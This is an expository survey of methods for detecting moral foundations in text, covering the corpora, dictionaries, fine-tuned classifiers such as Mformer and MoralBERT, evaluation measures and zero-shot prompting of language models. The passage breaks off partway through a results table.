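# How well large language models recognise moral foundations in text

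## Moral foundations and the task of finding them in text

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, identifies five kinds of concern, or foundations, that people treat as moral: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists developed it to explain why moral judgement varies between cultures and political camps, but social scientists also use it to classify text. To find out whether newspapers discuss immigration in terms of suffering or public order, for example, a researcher can label each sentence with the foundation it appeals to and count the labels. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, by Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, reports that researchers have in this way linked moral language to charitable donations, violent protest and the spread of messages online, among other things.

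Labelling by hand is slow, and the collections that interest social scientists contain millions of texts. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict words, can label them in bulk. It is hard to establish how well they do this, and published studies of the same models have reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a foundation, whose labels they took as correct and which measure they reported.

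### The theory

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first version of moral foundations theory in 2004. Lawrence Kohlberg's account, then the leading one in moral psychology, treated morality as reasoning about justice that matures in stages. Haidt found it too cerebral. He and Joseph drew instead on the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who had argued that many cultures moralise community and divinity as well as individual autonomy. They proposed four "intuitive ethics", concerned with suffering, reciprocity, hierarchy and purity, and described each as an evolved readiness to react that a culture then shapes. In later work with Jesse Graham and others, they split hierarchy into loyalty and authority, making five.

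In *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) set out the four claims behind moral foundation theory. The theory holds that some of human morality is innate, that culture modifies it, that people mostly make moral judgements by quick intuition, and that there are several moral principles, which can conflict. Psychologists still dispute parts of the theory, including whether the same five-foundation structure holds in every population.

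Each foundation has two poles, a virtue that upholds it and a vice that violates it. The table lists some of the anchor words that Hoover and colleagues gave their annotators.

| Foundation | Virtue pole | Typical words | Vice pole | Typical words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | care | protect, compassion | harm | kill, suffer |
| Fairness | fairness | equal, justice | cheating | unjust, dishonest |
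| Loyalty | loyalty | solidarity, nation | betrayal | betray, abandon |
| Authority | authority | duty, law | subversion | chaos, disorder |
| Sanctity | sanctity (often "purity") | sacred, pure | degradation | dirty, disgusting |

People often express one pole of a foundation without the other. Someone who condemns a beating may not praise kindness, so Hoover and colleagues had their annotators label all ten poles separately. Most tests of language models merge each pair into one foundation. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, defend merging them by arguing that cultures differ over what counts as a virtue, that the extra distinction adds noise to already noisy labels, and that some datasets don't include it.

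Psychologists also sort the foundations into two clusters. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individual people. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. The evidence for this grouping comes from questionnaires, where answers within a cluster tend to correlate. American liberals put most weight on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives weight all five more evenly.

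The list of foundations has remained open to revision. In his 2012 book *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, which covers resentment of domination and has oppression as its vice. He did so partly because economic conservatives complained that the theory had misdescribed their idea of fairness, which is that people should get what they have earned, even if that means unequal shares. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, addressed that complaint more directly by revising the theory again and introducing a questionnaire that splits fairness into equality and proportionality (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies). The questionnaire does not include liberty. In UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, the theory's developers described liberty,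 along with property, as a domain they were still exploring.

This matters when testing a model because collections of labelled text use different versions of the theory. Most do not include liberty, and one has equality and proportionality in place of fairness. Researchers who combine collections usually convert the labels back to the original five foundations, and a model trained on those five cannot answer "liberty".

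### What recognition asks

Recognition means saying which moral foundations a text expresses, without judging whether the text is right. A model gives a yes or no for each of the five foundations, and a text can express any combination of the five, including none. Many models first produce a score between 0 and 1 for each foundation, and the researcher picks a cut-off above which the score counts as a yes. The correct answers are the ones human annotators gave. Hoover and colleagues similarly described their annotators' job as deciding which categories of moral values, if any, are relevant to a document.

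An invented post helps to separate recognition from its neighbours:

> My cousin faked a burglary for the insurance money, so I reported him to the police. Now the whole family calls me a traitor, and that's fine with me. Being related to me doesn't give anyone the right to cheat.

The post expresses fairness, at the cheating pole, in its last sentence, and loyalty, at the betrayal pole, in the word "traitor". It doesn't express authority, although people often talk about authority when they discuss law and order. It mentions the police only as the recipients of the report, and nobody in it appeals to a duty to obey or complains of disorder.

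The writer endorses only the first of these. The text also includes the relatives' charge of betrayal, which the writer turns back on them. An annotator who counted only the writer's own commitments would leave out the loyalty label, but the Twitter guide's question about relevance to the document favours including it. The labels do not depend on whether the writer was right to call the police.

Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between describing and judging in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. They measured how often moral language appears in recorded conversations and Facebook posts, and they stress that they use "moral" in a purely descriptive sense. One of their examples for the harm label is a post arguing that punching a Nazi is not wrong. The writer is defending an act of violence, but the text still belongs under care/harm because it is about harm.

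A text may carry no label, one label or several. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of data and prompts for classifying moral and value language, therefore uses multilabel classification, in which each foundation gets its own yes or no, rather than multiclass classification, in which each text gets exactly one label. Most everyday sentences get no label because they have no moral content. Some texts moralise without invoking a particular foundation, such as "that's just wrong", and some annotation schemes label these "thin morality".

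Texts also commonly receive several labels, because moral concerns often occur together. The coding guide for the Twitter annotators says that a mention of prayer may indicate sanctity, and that a prayer for someone's recovery may also indicate care. Hoover and colleagues sometimes also asked annotators to name the main foundation in a text and then the secondary ones. The annotators agreed fairly well on which foundations were present but much less on which was the main one, so the researchers recommend recording only whether each foundation is present.

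Two further examples in that guide show why moral foundations are hard to identify in text. In one, a writer calls everything going on with abortion reprehensible. The same sentence would probably express fairness if a secular liberal wrote it, as a complaint about women's rights, but would more likely express sanctity if the writer were a conservative Christian. In the other, someone announces an intention to murder a dog because it is so cute, which would be about harm only if taken literally. The guide tells annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals and to infer what the author meant only where the inference is easy to defend. Annotators can still honestly disagree, and no instrument could settle who is right.

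### The labelled collections

Three large collections supply most of the training and test data, and a small set of vignettes serves as a cleaner check. The sizes and lengths below come from Chen and colleagues, and the shares come from Nguyen and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present in a tweet or comment if at least one annotator marked it, and in a news sentence if any part of the sentence fell inside a highlighted passage.

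| Collection | Texts | Average length | Labelled by | Rarest and commonest foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 34,987 tweets | 19 words | 13 trained students | sanctity 22%, care 41% |
| Reddit corpus | 17,886 comments | 42 words | 27 trained annotators | sanctity 10%, fairness 30% |
| News corpus | 34,262 sentences | 28 words | crowd workers | sanctity 20%, authority 25% |
| Vignettes | 132 descriptions | 17 words | the researchers who wrote them | one intended violation each |

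The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus held 35,108 tweets when Hoover and colleagues released it. The tweets cover seven subjects: the Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter movements, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo and a set of hateful or offensive messages. At least three annotators labelled each tweet. All thirteen annotators were undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California, and ten placed themselves on the liberal side. On a questionnaire scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for sanctity, so as a group they gave little weight to sanctity, one of the foundations they had to identify in the tweets.

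The tweets' moral content varies widely by subject. By majority vote, annotators found degradation in 636 of the 4,591 Hurricane Sandy tweets but in only 122 of the 4,424 about All Lives Matter. They labelled about nine in ten tweets in the hateful and offensive set "nonmoral".

The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus draws on twelve subreddits, which fall roughly into US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. It labels equality and proportionality separately, and also has a label for thin morality. Nguyen and colleagues merged the equality and proportionality labels into fairness and treated thin morality as expressing no foundation.

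Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021) collected the annotations for the news corpus in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, because they wanted a word list that reflected the intuitions of ordinary readers. They recruited 854 crowd workers through Prolific, with a mix of gender and party meant to match the US population, and 557 finished the work. The workers read articles published between November 2016 and January 2017 by ten outlets, ranging from Breitbart to *The New York Times* and *The Huffington Post*. For each article, a worker received one randomly chosen foundation and highlighted the passages that seemed to reflect it. The workers made 63,958 highlights across 1,010 articles. Nguyen and colleagues later split the articles into sentences and labelled a sentence if any part of it was highlighted.

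Because of that procedure, a missing label is weaker evidence that a foundation is absent than it is in the other two collections. Twitter annotators considered every foundation for every tweet, while each reader of the news articles looked for only one. Most articles had readers for at least four of the foundations, so some may have had nobody looking for sanctity, for example. An unmarked sentence in such an article is no evidence either way about sanctity.

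The Twitter and news collections are also deliberately richer in moral language than ordinary text. Hoover and colleagues used a measure of word similarity to score the tweets on each subject, then took the 500 highest for each of the ten poles and added 500 that scored near zero. Hopp and colleagues dropped any article that contained no words from an earlier moral dictionary. The shares that Nguyen and colleagues report add up to an average of about 1.6 foundations per tweet, 1.2 per news sentence and just under one per Reddit comment. These averages are on the high side, because a foundation counted even if only one annotator marked it.

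The political scientist Scott Clifford and his colleagues wrote the vignettes in 2015 to test how people classify moral violations. Each describes one act in a sentence. In one, a politician spends federal tax money on an extension to his own house (fairness); in another, a head cheerleader boos her school's team at a homecoming game (loyalty). The full set has 132 vignettes, including some for liberty, though Nguyen and colleagues used 115. The vignettes are useful because the intended answer is known in advance, but they are much easier to classify than tweets. Their grammar is clean, they contain no sarcasm, and the writers meant each one to illustrate a single foundation.

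### The kinds of model

An encoder model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its content. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018, and later relatives include RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Zangari and colleagues explain that BERT processes the whole sequence at once, so its representation of each word depends on the words on both sides. These models are small by current standards. The two original versions of BERT have 110 million and 340 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. An encoder does not answer questions on its own, so researchers add a small layer that converts its numbers into a prediction. Mformer, a classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built from RoBERTa, represents the whole text with 768 numbers taken from a special marker at the start. One further layer converts these into two probabilities, one that the foundation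 is present and one that it is absent. Mformer consists of five such models, one per foundation.

Instruction-tuned models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them first on general text and then on instructions paired with good responses, so a user can describe a task in plain language and get a usable answer. Because the output is text, researchers have to convert it into labels. Chen and colleagues ask for a 0 or a 1 for each foundation. Where the provider allows it, they also look up the model's probabilities for the tokens "0" and "1" and rescale them to sum to one, which gives a graded score. DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models they relied on most, did not fully support this through its official interface, so they had only its 0 or 1 answers.

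Zero-shot prompting means asking such a model for labels without giving it any labelled examples. A typical prompt states the task, gives instructions, supplies the text and specifies the answer format. A prompt that defines the foundations is still zero-shot, but one that includes labelled sample texts is few-shot. In zero-shot prompting, the model has to rely on what it learned about care or sanctity during its earlier training, which may well have covered the theory itself, since it is so widely discussed. The researcher still has to make small choices about the prompt, some of which turn out to matter, such as whether to ask about all five foundations in one request or in five separate ones.

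Fine-tuning continues a model's training on texts that people have labelled, adjusting its parameters over thousands of examples to bring its predictions closer to the human labels. Encoders are the models most often fine-tuned, but developers of larger models also sell fine-tuning as a service, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on sets of 50 to 30,000 examples. Besides the theory, a fine-tuned classifier learns the habits of the particular people who did the labelling, such as how readily they saw loyalty in a hashtag. Those habits help on an in-domain test, where the test texts come from the same source as the training data, but may help less or do harm on an out-of-domain test. A zero-shot model has not been trained on those annotators' labels, so comparing it with a fine-tuned model in-domain partly measures the benefit of that exposure.

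### The measures

Suppose annotators read 100 texts and find sanctity in 10. A model labels 15 of the texts as sanctity, and 6 of those labels are correct.

| | Model gives the label | Model withholds it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators found sanctity | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Annotators did not | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

All but one of the common measures can be read off this table.

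| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all 100 answers that are right | 87/100 = 0.87 |
| Precision | share of the labels given that are right | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Recall | share of the real cases that the model finds | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.48 |
| False negative rate | share of the real cases that it misses (1 − recall) | 4/10 = 0.40 |
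| False positive rate | share of the other texts that it labels wrongly | 9/90 = 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and (1 − false positive rate) | (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). It is closer than the ordinary average to the smaller of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by applying a label to every text, which gives perfect recall but very low precision. Each of the five foundations has its own table of correct and incorrect labels, so a study that reports a single F1 has combined the five in some way.

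Accuracy is the worst of these measures here. A program that never applied the sanctity label would be right on 90 of the 100 texts, which is more than the model in the table, even though the model found six of the ten sanctity cases. The program's recall would be 0, its false negative rate 1, and its balanced accuracy 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The rarer the foundation, the higher such a program's accuracy. Atari and colleagues found moral content of any kind in 4.7% of their recorded snippets of conversation and in 2.2% of Facebook posts, so a program that labelled every post as non-moral would agree with their Facebook result on almost 98% of posts.

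The missing measure is AUC, the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. If we pick one text at random from the 10 that express sanctity and one from the 90 that do not, AUC is the chance that the model gave the first a higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Nguyen and colleagues chose AUC for Mformer because it needs no cut-off and works for rare foundations.

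AUC depends on the scores themselves, but the table records only which side of the cut-off each text fell on. Pairing each of the 10 sanctity texts with each of the 90 others gives 900 pairs. In 6 × 81 = 486 of them, the sanctity text is above the cut-off and the other is below, so the order is right. In 4 × 9 = 36, the positions are reversed and the order is wrong. In the other 378, both texts are on the same side, so their order is unknown. The AUC of this model could therefore be anything from 0.54 to 0.96. If the model gives only yes-or-no answers, all 378 pairs are ties, and the convention of counting a tie as half gives (486 + 189)/900 = 0.75, which equals the balanced accuracy. A model can have a high AUC and still miss most of the sanctity texts if its sanctity scores all run low and the cut-off is set too high for them.

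F1 has a different weakness: it changes with the frequency of the foundation even when the model's error rates don't. If 40 of the 100 texts express the foundation, and the false negative rate stays at 0.40 and the false positive rate at 0.10, the model finds 24 of the 40 and wrongly labels 6 other texts. Precision doubles to 0.80 and F1 rises from 0.48 to 0.69, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.75 and accuracy falls to 0.78. The two frequencies, 10% and 40%, are close to the real ones for sanctity in the Reddit corpus and care in the Twitter corpus. F1 scores for these two are therefore not directly comparable, and much of any gap between them may have nothing to do with which concern is harder to recognise.

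By the same arithmetic, a model taken from these collections and applied to ordinary text would be wrong about most of the posts it flags. At the 2.2% rate that Atari and colleagues found on Facebook, 1,000 posts would contain 22 with moral content. A model with those error rates would find about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 98 others, so roughly one flagged post in eight would have moral content.

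## Fine-tuned classifiers: how they learn and what they score

### Counting words

Before researchers fine-tuned language models for this task, they counted words, and many still do. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary, by Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt, assigns 325 words and word beginnings to foundations. Its entry "venerat" counts both "venerating" and "veneration" towards authority. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released version 2.0, which has 2,104 words, in 2019. They started from words they thought typical of each foundation, searched by computer for words used in similar ways, and removed the unsuitable ones by hand. The extended dictionary that Hopp and colleagues derived from the news corpus has 3,270 words and gives each a weight for every foundation. The weight is the proportion of times that annotators looking for that foundation highlighted the word when they saw it, which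 is 0.32 for "suffer" and care.

To score a text with either of the first two dictionaries, a program counts the words that are on a foundation's list, then divides by the total number of words in the text. A loyalty score of 0.05 means that one word in twenty is on the loyalty list. With the extended dictionary, the program averages the weights of the dictionary words it finds in the text. None of these methods needs training, and anyone can check which words produced a score.

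Nguyen and colleagues give an example of how it fails. In a Reddit post of about 140 words, the writer has given up on a sister who is addicted to meth and "refuses" to let anyone help her. Version 2.0 lists "refuse" under authority, presumably because people refuse orders, so that single word marks the post as expressing authority. But nobody in the post gives or defies an order. The writer asks whether it is wrong to abandon a sister, which sounds much more like loyalty or care.

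The lists also differ. Only 281 words, less than half of the original dictionary, also appear in version 2.0. Version 2.0 puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so posts that merely mention a father score higher on authority. Such choices can change a study's conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of Reddit posts about family and marriage. Every foundation except fairness looked prominent with version 2.0, but only loyalty did with their own classifier, Mformer. They prefer Mformer's result because the classifier agrees better with human annotators on labelled text.

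### From a text to a label

Mformer, a standard example of a fine-tuned classifier, uses RoBERTa as its encoder. RoBERTa gives each token a list of numbers and revises these lists through twelve layers, using the other tokens in the text at each layer. By the last layer, the list for the start marker depends on the whole text, and a small added network turns it into the probabilities of "present" and "absent". The probability of "present" is the score, p.

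At first the scores are useless, because the added network starts with arbitrary parameters. Training corrects them with a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the annotators' labels. The usual one is binary cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of texts, pᵢ is the score of text i, and yᵢ is 1 if the text carries the label and 0 if it doesn't. For any given text, one of the two terms is zero. If a text expresses sanctity, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss by far the most. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters, in both the encoder and the added network, in the direction that lowers it. Nguyen and colleagues did this for 16 texts at a time. They tried between two and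 six passes through the data and kept the number that gave the best AUC on texts they had held back.

Nguyen and colleagues tried a single encoder with one output for each of the five foundations, and its AUCs were 11% to 19% lower than those of five separate models. The shared model takes a fifth of the storage, but they judged the loss in quality too large.

Anyone who needs labels must then choose a threshold. Mformer's scores are close to real frequencies (of the texts that score about 0.7, roughly 70% carry the label), which makes 0.5 a reasonable choice. Another common rule gives the label to a fixed share of the texts, those with the highest scores. Nguyen and colleagues measured what different shares do to precision and recall on their test texts:

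| Texts given the label | Sanctity: precision | Sanctity: recall | Sanctity: F1 | Care: precision | Care: recall | Care: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Top 20% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Top 50% | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The model is the same in every row, but its F1 for care ranges from 0.25 to 0.68. Under the fixed-share rule, if the top 20% of texts get the sanctity label, sanctity appears in 20% of the collection, whatever the texts contain. A researcher can still compare topics within the collection, but can't use the result to say how common sanctity is.

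### Why rare foundations distort training

Suppose that 10% of the training texts express sanctity, as in the Reddit corpus. A model that ignores the text and gives everything the same score has a loss of 0.69 if that score is 0.5, but only 0.33 if it is 0.1, the best constant score. The model can therefore halve its loss just by learning that sanctity is rare, but with a threshold of 0.5 it then never assigns the label. Training can get past this stage if there are enough sanctity texts to learn from, but a few dozen may be too few.

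The usual remedy is to increase the penalty for missed positives. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2023) multiplies the first term of the loss by a weight w, the number of texts without the label divided by the number with it. In the example, w is 9 and the best constant score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the model can no longer reduce its loss by favouring "absent" for sanctity on every text.

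With a weighted loss, the scores are no longer probabilities. If w is the weight on positive examples and q is the true chance that a text carries the label, the loss is lowest when the score is wq/(wq + 1 − q). With w at 9, a text with a one-in-ten chance of expressing sanctity gets a score of 0.5. If one text in ten expresses sanctity, a threshold of 0.5 then flags every text that is likelier than average to express it.

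Guo and colleagues trained their model with and without the weights on tweets about COVID-19, most of which concern care or harm, and tested both versions on 370 tweets by members of the US Congress. Without the weights, F1 was zero for six of the ten virtues and vices. With them, it was above zero for all ten, but often only slightly. The weighted model found 30 of the 31 tweets that expressed the virtue pole of sanctity, but its precision was 0.13, so it flagged about 230 of the 370. Its F1 was 0.22, compared with 0.15 for flagging every tweet.

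### Mformer

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mformer on the combined Twitter, Reddit and news corpora, 87,135 texts in all, and kept a tenth of them for testing. They used the any-annotator rule, which gives a text a label if at least one annotator marked it, because they thought annotators were more likely to miss a foundation than to see one that wasn't there. The rule also makes labels more common, so even sanctity appears in 19% of the combined texts. They left a news sentence out of a foundation's data if no annotator had checked its article for that foundation.

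These are the AUCs on the test texts:

| Foundation | Dictionary 2.0 | Extended dictionary | Simple classifier on fixed vectors | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Authority | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Sanctity | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Nguyen and colleagues produced the third column of scores by applying logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the output of a RoBERTa model they had not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning RoBERTa raised those scores by 0.04 to 0.07. They also ran logistic regression using only which words each text contains, and it scored 0.71 for sanctity and 0.78 for care, well above any of the dictionaries. Ignoring context is therefore only part of the problem with word lists, since a method that also ignores it does much better once it can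 fit its word weights to the annotators' labels.

Mformer's scores depended more on the source of the text than on the foundation. On tweets its AUC reached 0.91 for authority and 0.90 for fairness, while on news sentences it stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 for all five foundations. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the news labels are unreliable, since a sentence could get a label merely because a highlighted passage extended into it. If that is right, no classifier could score very high on those sentences. All these figures are for text from the same three sources as the training data, and Mformer has done worse in later tests on new kinds of text.

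### Training a model to ignore the source

Tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments differ in length, subject and vocabulary, and different people labelled them in different ways. A model trained on all three can use these differences to predict labels in its training data, but the shortcut fails on text from other sources.

Domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015, penalises the encoder for features that reveal where a text came from. A second classifier receives the encoder's numbers and predicts the source. Training improves this source classifier in the ordinary way, but when the correction passes back into the encoder its sign is reversed, so the encoder's parameters move in whatever direction makes the source harder to predict. In effect, the encoder minimises

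L = L(moral) − λ L(source)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Guo and colleagues, who applied the method to moral foundations, added two further terms that keep the encoder's output from drifting too far from what BERT originally produced. They also left the source classifier off for the first 15 of 60 passes through the data.

They needed these precautions because too strong a penalty removes useful information. A more basic problem is that care is much more common in tweets about the pandemic than in tweets about protests, so a feature that indicates care also helps identify the source, and the penalty discourages the model from using it.

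Guo and colleagues tested the method on 28 combinations of training and test data, drawn from the Twitter corpus, the news corpus, the COVID-19 tweets and the tweets from Congress. The model trained on unlabelled texts from the test collection, but not on its labels. The headline gain of 135% is relative. For a model trained on news and tested on the tweets from Congress, F1 rose to 0.33, from 0.14 for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The adversarial part alone raised F1 to 0.21, and the weighted loss accounted for the remaining increase.

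The other combinations show a similar split. Averaged over all 28, F1 was 0.28 for ordinary BERT, 0.31 with adversarial training and 0.37 with the weighted loss as well. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding the weights, which are much simpler than adversarial training, although Guo and colleagues did not report results for the weights alone. The full system did not always beat older methods. One of these needs no labelled texts and compares a text's average word vector with that of each foundation's dictionary words. It scored 0.38 on the Twitter corpus, while the full system scored between 0.26 and 0.35 when trained on any one of the other collections. The full system beat this method only when trained on the Congress tweets together with at least one other collection, and reached 0.43 with all three.

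Nguyen and colleagues knew of this work but did not use its approach for Mformer. They argued that ordinary training on varied data has fewer settings to tune and makes it easier to add a new source. However, they did not include Guo and colleagues' system among their baselines.

### MoralBERT

In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT with and without the adversarial part. They used class weights in both versions, so their comparison isolates the effect of the adversarial part, which Guo and colleagues' comparison could not. They trained a separate model for each of the ten virtues and vices, on 20,628 tweets from the Twitter corpus, 13,995 Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. They gave a text a label if at least half of its annotators agreed on it.

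The Reddit corpus doesn't distinguish virtues from vices, so Preniqi and colleagues split its labels with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text sounds. A gloomy comment about looking after a dying parent could therefore be labelled harm instead of care. Some of MoralBERT's apparent errors on individual virtues and vices may be errors in these labels.

The table gives F1 on a held-out fifth of the combined data. The word list is MoralStrength, an expanded version of the original dictionary.

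| Label | Word list | Zero-shot GPT-4 | MoralBERT | MoralBERT, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Harm | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cheating | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Betrayal | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Subversion | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
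| Sanctity (virtue pole) | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Degradation | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Rarity doesn't explain which labels MoralBERT recognised poorly. The virtue pole of sanctity was the rarest of the ten labels, with 715 texts, yet MoralBERT did reasonably well on it, perhaps because religious vocabulary makes it easy to recognise. Degradation had 1,045 texts, but MoralBERT scored lowest on it, below even the word list.

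Preniqi and colleagues report that MoralBERT's average F1 is between 11% and 32% higher than that of word lists, word embeddings and zero-shot GPT-4. These are percentage points, and the two ends of the range come from different measures. One is the F1 in the table above, which measures only how well the model finds texts with the label. The other, macro F1, averages this with a second F1 for finding texts without the label. A high score on this second F1 is easy to get when the label is rare. If 5% of texts carry a label, a program that never assigns it scores 0.97. The figures below are for the adversarial version, which averaged 0.48 on the F1 in the table and 0.73 on macro F1.

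| Compared with | F1 for the label | Gain in points | Relative gain | Macro F1 | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot GPT-4 | 0.31 | 17 | 55% | 0.62 | 11 | 18% |
| Word list | 0.26 | 22 | 85% | 0.61 | 12 | 20% |
| Word embeddings | 0.16 | 32 | 200% | 0.57 | 16 | 28% |

The 11 is the gain over GPT-4 in macro F1, and the 32 is the gain over word embeddings in the other measure. The 17 points are the right measure of how much better MoralBERT was than GPT-4 at finding moral language, but they apply only to text from MoralBERT's own sources, labelled by the same people as its training data.

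MoralBERT lost its lead when Preniqi and colleagues trained it on only the tweets and Reddit comments and tested it on the Facebook posts, a kind of text it had not seen in training. Average F1 was 0.22 for the ordinary version and 0.24 for the adversarial one, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4. Adversarial training raised F1 by 0.02 or 0.03 on both familiar text and the Facebook posts, close to its average effect in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

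Preniqi and colleagues also trained models for liberty, which most classifiers leave out, using new annotations for part of the Twitter corpus. The adversarial version scored 0.66 on text like its training data, compared with 0.24 for GPT-4. When trained only on tweets, it scored 0.19 on the Facebook posts, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4.

### Use in later studies

These systems date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers now use Mformer and MoralBERT mainly as baselines. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, compare both with CHARM, a classifier they built by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. CHARM trained on 30% of the texts available to Mformer, plus 3,245 tweets in four languages for which annotators had marked the words that justified each label. F1 on the three main corpora came out as follows:

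| Model | Twitter corpus | Reddit corpus | News corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralBERT | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Mformer | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| CHARM | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

A classifier from 2024 still led on the Twitter corpus in September 2026, ahead of a model about seventy times the size of BERT. MoralBERT's low scores are probably partly due to the labels. Fu and Rizoiu used Mformer's test sets, where a label needs only one annotator to choose it, but MoralBERT was trained on labels that half the annotators had to agree on.

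*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) also compares encoders of this kind with Claude and GPT models. Researchers still use word counts, and Mformer can serve as a check on them. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses the Moral Foundations Dictionary to measure which values language models appeal to when they explain their decisions. Because wordier models might have scored higher just by writing more, the researchers rescored the same explanations with Mformer and found the same patterns.

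## Zero-shot language models on the same text

Mformer and MoralBERT did best on text from their training sources, but a researcher can use a zero-shot model on a new collection without training it first. Tests of zero-shot models on the Twitter and Reddit corpora have led to conflicting advice. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, recommend GPT models to social scientists, while *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* concludes that prompting cannot reliably replace fine-tuning.

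### Entailment and prompting

A model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, can classify text without training on moral labels. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and gives three probabilities that add up to one: that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To look for moral foundations, a researcher uses the text as the premise and writes one hypothesis for each label.

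Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, used the template "This text conveys the moral values of", followed by the name of one of the ten virtues and vices. Their model was a version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people had sorted into the three classes. They computed a score for each label from the probabilities of entailment (e) and neutrality (n):

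score = e / (e + n)

A text got every label that scored at least 0.50, and a text with no such label counted as non-moral.

An earlier version of the method divided by e + c instead, where c is the probability of contradiction. Bulla and colleagues dropped contradiction because they already had separate labels for virtues and vices, so a text that contradicts "care" should get the label "harm". The change can affect whether a text gets a label. With e = 0.30, n = 0.20 and c = 0.50, the score is 0.60 by the new formula and 0.375 by the old one, so the text now gets the label even though the model gives contradiction the highest probability.

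The other way is to ask a generative model directly. Bulla and colleagues used one prompt to ask Davinci, the largest version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, whether the sentence had moral content and, if so, which of the five pairs it reflected according to moral foundations theory. Davinci therefore had the name of the theory, whereas the entailment model had only a word such as "fairness" or "degradation", and neither received definitions.

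### Scores that include non-moral text

Bulla and colleagues tested both methods on the three parts of the Reddit corpus: everyday moral life, US politics and French politics. They kept a label if at least half of a comment's annotators had chosen it. For comparison, they fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on each part and tested it on the other two.

The main measure was a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, weighted by how many comments carry it. "Non-moral" counted as a label and was by far the most common, covering 80% of the French comments. Each cell in the table below gives the weighted F1, followed by the unweighted average of F1 over the five foundations.

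| Model | Everyday life | US politics | French politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.66 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.20 |
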